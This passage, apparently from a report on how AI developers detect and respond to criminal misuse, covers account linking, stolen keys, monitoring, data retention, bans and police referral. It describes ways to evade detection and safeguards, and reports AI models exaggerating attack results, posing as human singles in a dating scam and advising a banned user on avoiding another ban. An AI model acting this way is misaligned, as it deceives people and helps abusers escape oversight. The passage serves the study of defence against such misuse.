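A fraud can also consist entirely of ordinary conversation. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human, in which Claude played many of the supposed singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for in-app coins to keep talking. The instructions to Claude resembled those of a legitimate role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed either the payments or the deception. The volume of messages and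 the number of personas were much stronger evidence of fraud.

### Links between accounts

A developer can find accounts that belong together by comparing how people pay, which networks and devices they connect from, and what they send. The 2026 report's most detailed example is an attempt, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on Claude's answers. Nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. Their software also inserted the same prompt into each request.

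Any one of these links may have an innocent explanation. Students share a university's network, families share bank cards, and thousands of programmers copy the same published prompt. Criminals also try to remove the links. One group opened accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces using residential proxies and special browser profiles that disguise a device.

Criminals may find it harder to give up text they reuse than a payment card or a network address, because effective instructions take time to write. Propaganda operators in Anthropic's report used the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

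Even a strong link may not lead to the person responsible. Anthropic traced one account's sign-ins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used, but the account belonged to a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the Alibaba accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies.

For this reason, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts instead of banning them one at a time. Its systems can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who fail.

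### Stolen keys and sessions

Requests made with a stolen API key arrive under the name of a real company, with its payment history and record of legitimate use, so the thief does not need a convincing false identity. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an extortion group that used one victim's key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. A political hacker ran a separate campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker's software searched public software packages for keys their owners had exposed by mistake, tested them and rotated among those that worked. This mixed the hacker's requests with the owners' own.

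If a company sends 10,000 requests a day and a thief using its account adds 50, the thief's requests make up only about 0.5% of the traffic and would barely change an average over the whole account. To notice the thief, the developer has to compare parts of the traffic with what the customer normally does. A customer-service company that suddenly starts mapping strangers' networks from an unfamiliar address deserves attention, though it may have hired a penetration tester. The quickest way to find out is to ask the company.

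Criminals can take over personal accounts in a similar way. In September 2026, Thailand's national cyber-response team, ThaiCERT, warned about malware that copies users' signed-in sessions (*Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*, 2026). Intruders had used the copied sessions to enter Claude accounts and consume the owners' usage allowances. The malware came from elsewhere on the users' computers, not from Claude, so a developer may be able to detect the intrusion only from a change in the account's activity.

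### False alarms and human review

Criminals are rare, which makes blocking disruptive and also affects monitoring. If the invented figures from the blocking example are applied to accounts instead of sessions, 100 of 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, and an automated flag catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 0.5% of the others. A second review checks each flagged account's history and links to other accounts, and keeps the flag on 80% of the malicious accounts and 2% of the innocent ones.

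| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the automated flag | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% |
| After the second review | 72 | About 100 | 42% |

The second review makes the work manageable by cutting the time one person would need to check the flagged accounts, at 15 minutes each, from about 1,270 hours to 43. But it also clears 18 malicious accounts that the automated flag had caught, so 28 of the original 100 go undetected. If the developer banned every remaining account, it would still ban more innocent people than criminals.

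This improvement depends on the second review using different information. If the first check wrongly flags a penetration tester for writing an exploit, a second check that looks only at the same exploit will probably make the same mistake. Evidence that the tester has done similar work for years at the same company might correct it.

The results also depend on how common criminals are among users. If 1,000 of the million accounts were malicious, the same automated flag would be right about 15% of the time instead of 1.8%. A developer whose product attracts many criminals could therefore report much better figures even if its detector is no better.

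A person who reviews a flagged account can read the exchanges in context and look for an innocent explanation. In Anthropic's computer-use project, the team also measured the automated reports against reviewers' decisions, then rewrote the summariser's instructions to improve its results. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company may also use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team.

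Reviewers could misuse the conversations they read. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read conversations in the business data it began storing in June 2026, and only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change.

### Risk scores for 832 banned accounts

The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues shows how Anthropic decides which accounts are most dangerous. The company summarized the activity of each of the 832 banned accounts, extracted the techniques from each summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

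Anthropic then gave each account holder an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score has three components: the threat actor's profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the harm that occurred or could have occurred.

Security specialists often calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if it lacks one essential element. Anthropic adds its components instead, because it wants to know which cases need attention and one of the components is often missing or unclear.

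Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user scores 0 out of 1 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.8 for potential harm. Multiplying these scores gives 0, so the case would be overlooked, while averaging them gives about 57 out of 100. In their other example, a criminal has built working malware but has no known victim. If the harm score is 0, multiplying again gives 0, and the developer would overlook the case when it might still be able to prevent an attack.

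Someone with no criminal intent, such as an authorised tester, can also get a substantial score, so the score can justify a closer look but does not establish guilt.

Lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network, was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 account holders who used AI for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Some techniques, including copying passwords from a compromised system and planting hidden scripts on web servers, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users.

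Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques a person used had a correlation of 0.27. Squaring these figures shows that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores and the number of techniques for about 7%. Whether people used a chat product, the API or a coding agent also made no clear difference.

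The number of techniques an account holder uses is not enough to judge their risk. The operator of a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account holder used 16, but several whom Anthropic rated low risk used more than 30. The operator built software that let Claude Code run the tools, choose the next step and connect the stages of an attack with little human help. ATT&CK has no category for this, so Anthropic is developing separate ways to detect it.

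These results suggest that monitoring systems should give more weight to actions inside a victim's network than to signs of expertise. However, a rule based only on lateral movement would have missed 778 of the 832 accounts.

The study included no innocent accounts, so it cannot show how many innocent users such a rule would flag, such as penetration testers who move through networks with the owners' permission. Anthropic also devised the score and selected the accounts it scored. It says its scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, so part of the association may come from how it built the score.

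The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but this rise is also hard to interpret. The share of serious attackers among banned accounts would rise if Anthropic's investigators became better at finding them, even if the attackers' behaviour had not changed. Guru and colleagues cite more requests for work inside networks as evidence of a real change. They also conclude that more threat actors are using AI, but a rising share within a selected sample cannot establish that the total number of these actors has grown.

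### How long the evidence lasts

A developer can connect requests only if it or someone else has kept them. If requests are deleted after 30 days, a criminal who prepares an attack in January and returns in March may look like two unrelated users. Longer storage would preserve more evidence but would also leave more private text for someone to steal, misuse or demand.

Under zero data retention, a developer can run automated checks while it processes a request, but it keeps no text to compare with other requests later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. These checks can therefore miss people who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research.

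Anthropic responded to this problem by ending zero data retention for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the affected models, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were added on November 9. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

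Anthropic's 2026 report describes a platform that exploited zero retention. It gave life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. The case concerned research on dangerous viruses, not fraud or intrusion, but a criminal group could hide its prompts in the same way.

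Many businesses objected to the new retention rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle material that only certain people may see, and each additional company that stores it requires new contracts and audits. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers generally understood the security argument, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that required retention.

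### Monitoring data that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic have since developed similar compromises, in which the customer stores the text and the developer's software analyses it.

OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy. Prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and, when they find one, report only its category and severity to OpenAI. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it. OpenAI can take enforcement action based on this limited information, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the text. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* dates the start of the rollout to September 22. OpenAI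 requires the system for zero-retention projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for approved security teams.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards shortly after OpenAI's preview. The system examines a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and evidence of stolen keys. Alerts go directly to the customer's own staff for review. Customers can choose to hold the data themselves, control the encryption keys and exclude Anthropic's reviewers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported on November 25 that the system had entered public beta. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention.

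The main arrangements as of late 2026 differ in who stores the text and who can read it:

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Can software compare requests over time? | Can the developer's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention alone | Nobody, once the developer has processed the request | No | No |
| Anthropic's standard rule for its most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud host, for at least 30 days | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers can read text that Anthropic holds, for example after a flag |
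| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer | Yes | No, unless the customer shares it |
| OpenAI's private retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Yes | No, unless the law requires it |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | Yes | No |

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material. It also reserves the right to store and read flagged text from particular customers if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

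"Zero data retention" thus no longer always means that nobody keeps the data. The Stack pointed out that Anthropic's new system still requires customers to store data that the company can monitor. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Gogia considers the approach technically feasible but expects verification to be difficult, and adds that customers now do the investigating.

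That suits a company whose key has been stolen, because it knows its own employees and contractors and wants the thief out. It works less well if the customer is the criminal, or if the employee who receives the alerts is involved. OpenAI's limited signal gives OpenAI some basis for acting even then, but its staff cannot read the text to check whether the alert is right. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, so it relies more on deciding who is eligible and on classifiers that block requests in real time to deal with dishonest customers.

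Neither company's announcement reports how many attacks this monitoring has caught that checks on single requests missed. The examples show that such attacks exist, but not how much keeping the data improves customers' security.

### The objection that monitoring is surveillance

In the invented example of a million accounts, the developer scans the conversations of 999,900 innocent people to find 100 criminals, and wrongly flags about 5,000 innocent people. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal problems, and may reasonably object to a company searching those conversations for signs of crime. Governments may also want the data the company has stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now "adjacent concepts".

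Developers reply that software does most of the reading and that few employees can see the results. This reduces the intrusion, but a false alarm has consequences even if nobody acts on it. For example, Anthropic may keep a wrongly flagged consumer chat for up to two years.

Developers could also rely more on tools that study large groups of users. Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations and groups similar ones to show how people use the company's models. Sumers and colleagues distinguish this broad view from their own method, which examines individual users in depth and is available only to the safeguards team. Looking for general trends intrudes less on any one person, but a developer that wants to stop a scam eventually has to find the account behind it.

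Monitoring also serves the interests of the people it protects. The victims of a fraud never agreed to the criminal's use of a model, and a company whose key has been stolen may want the developer to notice. These interests support narrow searches for serious crime more than they support storing everything in case it becomes useful or using the records for unrelated purposes.

A company can also limit its own access by technical means, so that users do not have to rely entirely on its promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private computing infrastructure, argues that such designs offer "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Tetali names appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. For example, an outside auditor might confirm that one version of the monitoring software reveals only an alert, but the next update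 could change that.

So far, these technical protections are mostly for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention either. Individual users still depend on OpenAI's rules about who may read their conversations and when the company deletes them.

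## From a flagged account to a ban, a police report or a lawsuit

Monitoring gives a developer a list of suspicious accounts and an initial assessment of each. Before acting, the developer must find out what the account holder is doing, who else is involved and who might be harmed. Anthropic and OpenAI have teams of investigators for this work, and their case reports are the best public evidence of how enforcement works. The companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports may leave out failed investigations.

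### How an investigation proceeds

Some cases begin with reports from outside the company. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports alongside automated detection. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operator in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project investigating the Wagner mercenary group.

Investigators first confirm the abuse, often by comparing conversations with public information. OpenAI examined a group of accounts that wrote advertisements and messages for at least six fake law firms, which offered to recover money people had lost to scams and demanded upfront fees and deposits. A real lawyer might have typed many of the same prompts, but investigators found no evidence that the firms had licences, and their street addresses did not appear to exist. One linked website imitated the FBI's internet crime unit.

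Some account holders help to identify themselves. A few workers in Cambodian scam centres asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

Next, investigators look for related accounts and the organisation behind them. Anthropic connected about 70 news websites that posed as independent to one account at a French advertising agency. The agency had registered the web addresses within ten weeks and hosted the sites on shared infrastructure.

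Investigators must also decide when to act. An immediate ban protects the next victim but warns the operators, who may then abandon accounts the developer has not yet found. Watching for longer can reveal those accounts and the names of more victims, but the crimes continue in the meantime.

Anthropic faced this choice in September 2025, when it detected a spying campaign that it made public that November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests.

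Anthropic took ten days to map the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Investigators also had to check the results recorded in the sessions, because Claude sometimes exaggerated them and reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

Ten days is a long time compared with some recent attacks. In one of the 2026 extortion cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who waits a day to see where such an attack leads may be too late to stop it.

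After a ban, investigators use what they learned to improve detection. Anthropic turned the propaganda operator's habits into automated checks for similar operations. The remaining work is to warn victims and inform the authorities. A company named in an attacker's commands is fairly easy to reach, but the target of a romance scam may appear in the records only as a first name and a pasted message.

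### Extortion with other people's keys

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did not share a single team or set of tools. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. The operator used these, along with access tokens stolen from programmers, to gain entry in most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this person. The operator also ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police.

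The affiliates copied more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its business customers.

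During several break-ins, the attackers stole the victims' AI keys, including the one they used for three weeks. Their targets in that time included a French retail chain. An ordinary ban does not work well against a stolen key because closing the account interrupts the business of the victim who owns it. The developer or customer can cancel the key instead, but a thief who is still inside the customer's systems may take the replacement. In a separate case, Anthropic found malware that kept collecting new sign-in sessions from infected computers after their owners had reset their accounts.

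The attacker who claimed bug-bounty payments from extorted companies also appeared to collect other people's bounty reports to study targets. This makes it harder for investigators to check for innocent explanations. A developer can ask a bounty programme whether it paid a user, but a payment would not show whether the user had also stolen the company's data.

Anthropic banned the accounts it associated with the affiliates and added measures to detect their return. It also contacted government authorities, other companies and victims.

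### Spies who automated the repair of their malware

Security products often recognise malware by traces of earlier versions. Once defenders have such a trace, attackers have to spend time and money building something new. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to reduce that time and expense. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

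Anthropic considers the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The investigation identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

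Microsoft described the hotel attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its report, so that part of the case has outside support. The account of the rebuilding process depends much more on Anthropic, which could see the agents' instructions and results.

Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders develop them. Its report shows that the group automated the rebuilding of its malware, but doesn't measure how long each new version remained undetected. If the rebuilding is as fast as Anthropic suggests, a list of malware fingerprints will soon be out of date. The developer can still interrupt it by cutting off the group's access to the model, but malware already on victims' machines would continue to run, and the operators could connect their software to another model.

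The same report found that lone individuals, criminal groups and state services used methods like those of the November 2025 campaign. Some used offensive software that anyone can download, so banning the accounts behind that campaign could not stop its methods from spreading.

### A dating scam run like a sales office

The fake Indonesian dating agency that OpenAI reported in February 2026 had departments, supervisors and performance records. Its operators bought social media advertisements for a service called "Klub Romantis" and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram.

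There, people and automated personas built the romance. A supposed mentor then pressed each man to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment. Finally, the scammers invented a fee or penalty to extract as much as possible, a step they called the "kill". The scammers used ChatGPT to help write and translate messages and to produce daily reports listing the victims and the amount they hoped to take from each.

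These reports gave investigators an unusually detailed record, but the criminals had written the figures themselves. The inputs suggested that the network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and scam workers may exaggerate to please their supervisors.

OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, so the network lost the tools it had used for translation, part of its chatbot and some of its office work. But OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements had done much to attract victims, and other companies have to remove advertisements, close Telegram accounts and freeze bank accounts.

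### What bans achieve

Many banned users try to come back. The life-science research platform did, and so did the operators who were copying Claude's abilities. Such groups lose some time and money when they are banned, but they plan for it.

Some users continue by other means when a model refuses to help. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort also used AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI banned the account and so lost a source of information about what the operators did next.

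Stolen keys make it even easier to continue. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI company's testing system, stole its keys to several developers' models and immediately began using the stolen keys instead of the criminal's own. Someone then used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt failed, so the access restrictions protected Anthropic's newest model, but the criminal continued to use older ones.

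Bans also help create a market for stolen access. Brokers sell stolen keys and sign-in sessions to resellers, who offer customers cheap access and replace each key when it stops working. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold access advertised as discounted Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic passwords and sold them to other resellers.

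A criminal who uses several models may lose little from any one ban. A French-speaking political hacker compared findings from different models while attacking parties, media outlets and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets.

Early action can achieve more. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's propaganda network before the network built a real audience, although it had already published at least 8,913 articles. Most of these drew little response, so the network might have failed even without the ban.

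Developers cannot easily measure how often banned users return. They can count the returning users they recognise, but someone who comes back under a new identity and is never caught looks the same in the records as someone who gave up. A low recorded rate of return could therefore mean that bans deter people or that the developer is bad at recognising those who return.

### Mistaken bans and appeals

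Counts of appeals are a poor measure of wrongful bans for a similar reason. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to innocent people. Thirty of the innocent people appeal, along with 50 guilty ones, and the developer restores the accounts of 20 innocent people. It could report that 25% of appeals succeeded or that it reversed 2% of its bans, although 10% of the bans were wrong.

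Innocent users may not appeal because they have found another product, or because they do not want a company to read their conversations again. Criminals have reason to appeal, since it takes little effort and may restore an established account. A developer could estimate its real error rate by having new reviewers examine a random sample of bans without telling them the original decision. This would catch careless judgments, but not cases where the record never included a relevant fact, such as a contract for a penetration test.

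The user also needs to know enough about the accusation to answer it. But the developer has a reason to withhold details, because a criminal could use them to avoid detection. The developer can often resolve this by asking the user for evidence without revealing what triggered the flag. For example, a security tester can supply a client's written permission, which the developer can confirm with the client.

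### When developers tell the police

A ban removes someone from one service. Only the authorities can arrest a suspect or search a house, so a developer that finds evidence of a serious crime must consider whether to contact them.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company handles potentially violent users. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious harm in more detail and assess the risk against set criteria, consulting mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This standard suits threats of violence but is harder to apply to a theft of passenger records, in which nobody may be in physical danger. For cyber operations, Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves much more to the company's judgment.

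The police can also approach the developer. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Investigators in the invented phishing case would need legal process, since the importer had lost money but nobody's life was at risk.

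OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025:

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information other than content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

These requests may concern any kind of crime, including crimes unrelated to the suspect's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI often discloses data when it receives legal process, but it did so for only one of ten emergency requests. The totals do not show why it disclosed nothing for the other nine, which may have lacked a real emergency or asked for data OpenAI did not have.

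Reporting more users would alert police to more threats, but it would also send officers to the homes of people who were writing fiction, joking or describing a passing thought. It might discourage people in distress from telling a chatbot about violent feelings. A developer that reports too few users may withhold the only warning anyone had.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), five of the dead were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not told the police. The case has influenced the debate over when developers should report their users more than any cybercrime has.

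O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, how the company had handled the account. An automated system had detected it, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to contact the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

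The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who opened new accounts after a ban for violent activity, but it missed hers. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. According to a Mother Jones investigation described in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid another ban.

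OpenAI thus made two mistakes, one technical and one of judgment. Its system failed to recognise a returning user, and the company accepts that the system should have done better. OpenAI also decided not to call the police, based on its judgment of what the first account showed in June 2025. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the victims for that decision.

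No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received a warning about eight months in advance, perhaps without a target or date, and would have needed legal grounds to act on it. They might also have combined it with information that OpenAI did not have. This is the best argument for reporting uncertain cases, since the developer cannot know what the police already have on file.

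### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI's representatives on February 24. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not act quickly, according to The Logic.

In a letter two days later, O'Leary said that OpenAI had already relaxed its referral criteria, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated flags.

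The statement about the June 2025 account is hard to test. OpenAI made it knowing how the case had ended, and warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. The letter dates the change in criteria only to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer Global News's question about exactly when the new rules took effect.

Altman spoke to Solomon on March 4. According to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, the minister said Altman had agreed to apply the new standard to cases OpenAI had flagged in the past. This could matter a great deal, because people whom reviewers had decided not to report might still be dangerous. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm the promise.

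OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The announcement gave no figures for how many referrals concerned violence, how many were in Canada or how often police found a real threat. The company also said ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and respond more cautiously when a user's recent chats contained warning signs.

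The Canadian government's main response is Bill C-34, which would regulate large social media platforms and AI chatbots. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had also asked for changes to the criminal law. Fraser's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee on December 5 and that members were due to consider amendments in the new year.

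The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A company would also have to publish a safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the police, so this provision would not itself oblige a company to have criteria or to report anyone. The regulator would receive the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances of each case. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything else that could damage an investigation.

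These provisions on police notification concern risks of death or serious bodily harm, so they would not cover an extortion gang or a romance scam that a developer found unless someone's physical safety was also at risk.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) presents the problem as a balance between safety and privacy. He favours disclosure about how companies make these decisions over a general increase in reports to police. Published criteria would let outsiders debate the threshold for referral before the next case, but would not show whether reviewers had applied it well. To check that, someone independent would need to examine a sample of the cases reviewers did not refer.

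Canadian authorities have had trouble obtaining OpenAI's records on the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the case that started the debate. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that Sharma said the company would not give the province the attacker's conversations. The province's independent privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order. Victims and their families have also filed lawsuits.

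### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

A developer can also sue. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It later named their network Storm-2139.

According to Microsoft, members of the network collected customers' keys exposed on public websites and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for producing harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities and other people who had not consented. Microsoft divided the participants into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

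This group used accounts that belonged to Microsoft's own customers, so banning accounts could not stop it. Microsoft cancelled the access it had identified and got the court's permission to seize a website central to the operation. The seizure disrupted the service and gave investigators new evidence. Members of the network began to speculate about who Microsoft had identified. Some posted personal information about the company's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members.

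In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer cases to American and foreign police.

A civil suit can thus reach websites and evidence that a ban cannot, and a company can file one without waiting for a prosecutor. But a court in Virginia cannot easily collect damages from a defendant in Iran, and a seizure does not erase copies of software that members have already downloaded. Lawsuits are also too slow and expensive for most of the accounts that developers ban. They make more sense against a group that sells its tools to many others, because taking one website offline can cut off all its customers at once.

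## What outside security researchers detect, and how findings are shared

A developer can only ban or sue people it finds, and outside security researchers sometimes find them first. The researchers examine victims' networks, captured malware, criminal forums and servers that criminals have left open. They can use this evidence to show that a crime took place, but they usually find it harder to establish whether AI played a part and which model the criminals used.

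### Clues on a victim's network

A victim's records contain the commands an intruder ran, which look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. The security firm Sophos had unusually direct evidence of AI use in May 2026, when it found about a dozen AI agents at work inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that an attacker coordinated them through a commercial coding assistant. The agents wrote malware and tested it against three companies' security products, each on its own virtual machine. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of evading detection, which the attacker later used to steal data and deploy ransomware.

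Investigators more often have only indirect signs. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded that a China-aligned group it calls UTA0388 used language models for phishing. It based this on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, but cautioned that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. A careless human team with ordinary automation might leave some of the same signs.

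OpenAI had evidence that Volexity lacked. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with public reports on the group. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some of the code the account holders worked on resembled malware that Volexity and another firm, Proofpoint, had described. Volexity could connect the group to its targets, and OpenAI could see what the account holders asked for, so the two companies' reports are much stronger together than either is alone. OpenAI could also assess the model's effect, and found that it made the work faster and more fluent but added no new offensive ability.

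Speed is another weak sign of AI use, because people with good scripts can also work fast. India's national cyber-response team, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 of AI-assisted attacks on financial companies. In one campaign, the time between entry and final damage fell from days to a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). CERT-In also warned that attackers altered business records or approvals, and the victim's normal payment process then sent out the money. A bank can use that warning without knowing what AI contributed.

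### Code that looks machine-written

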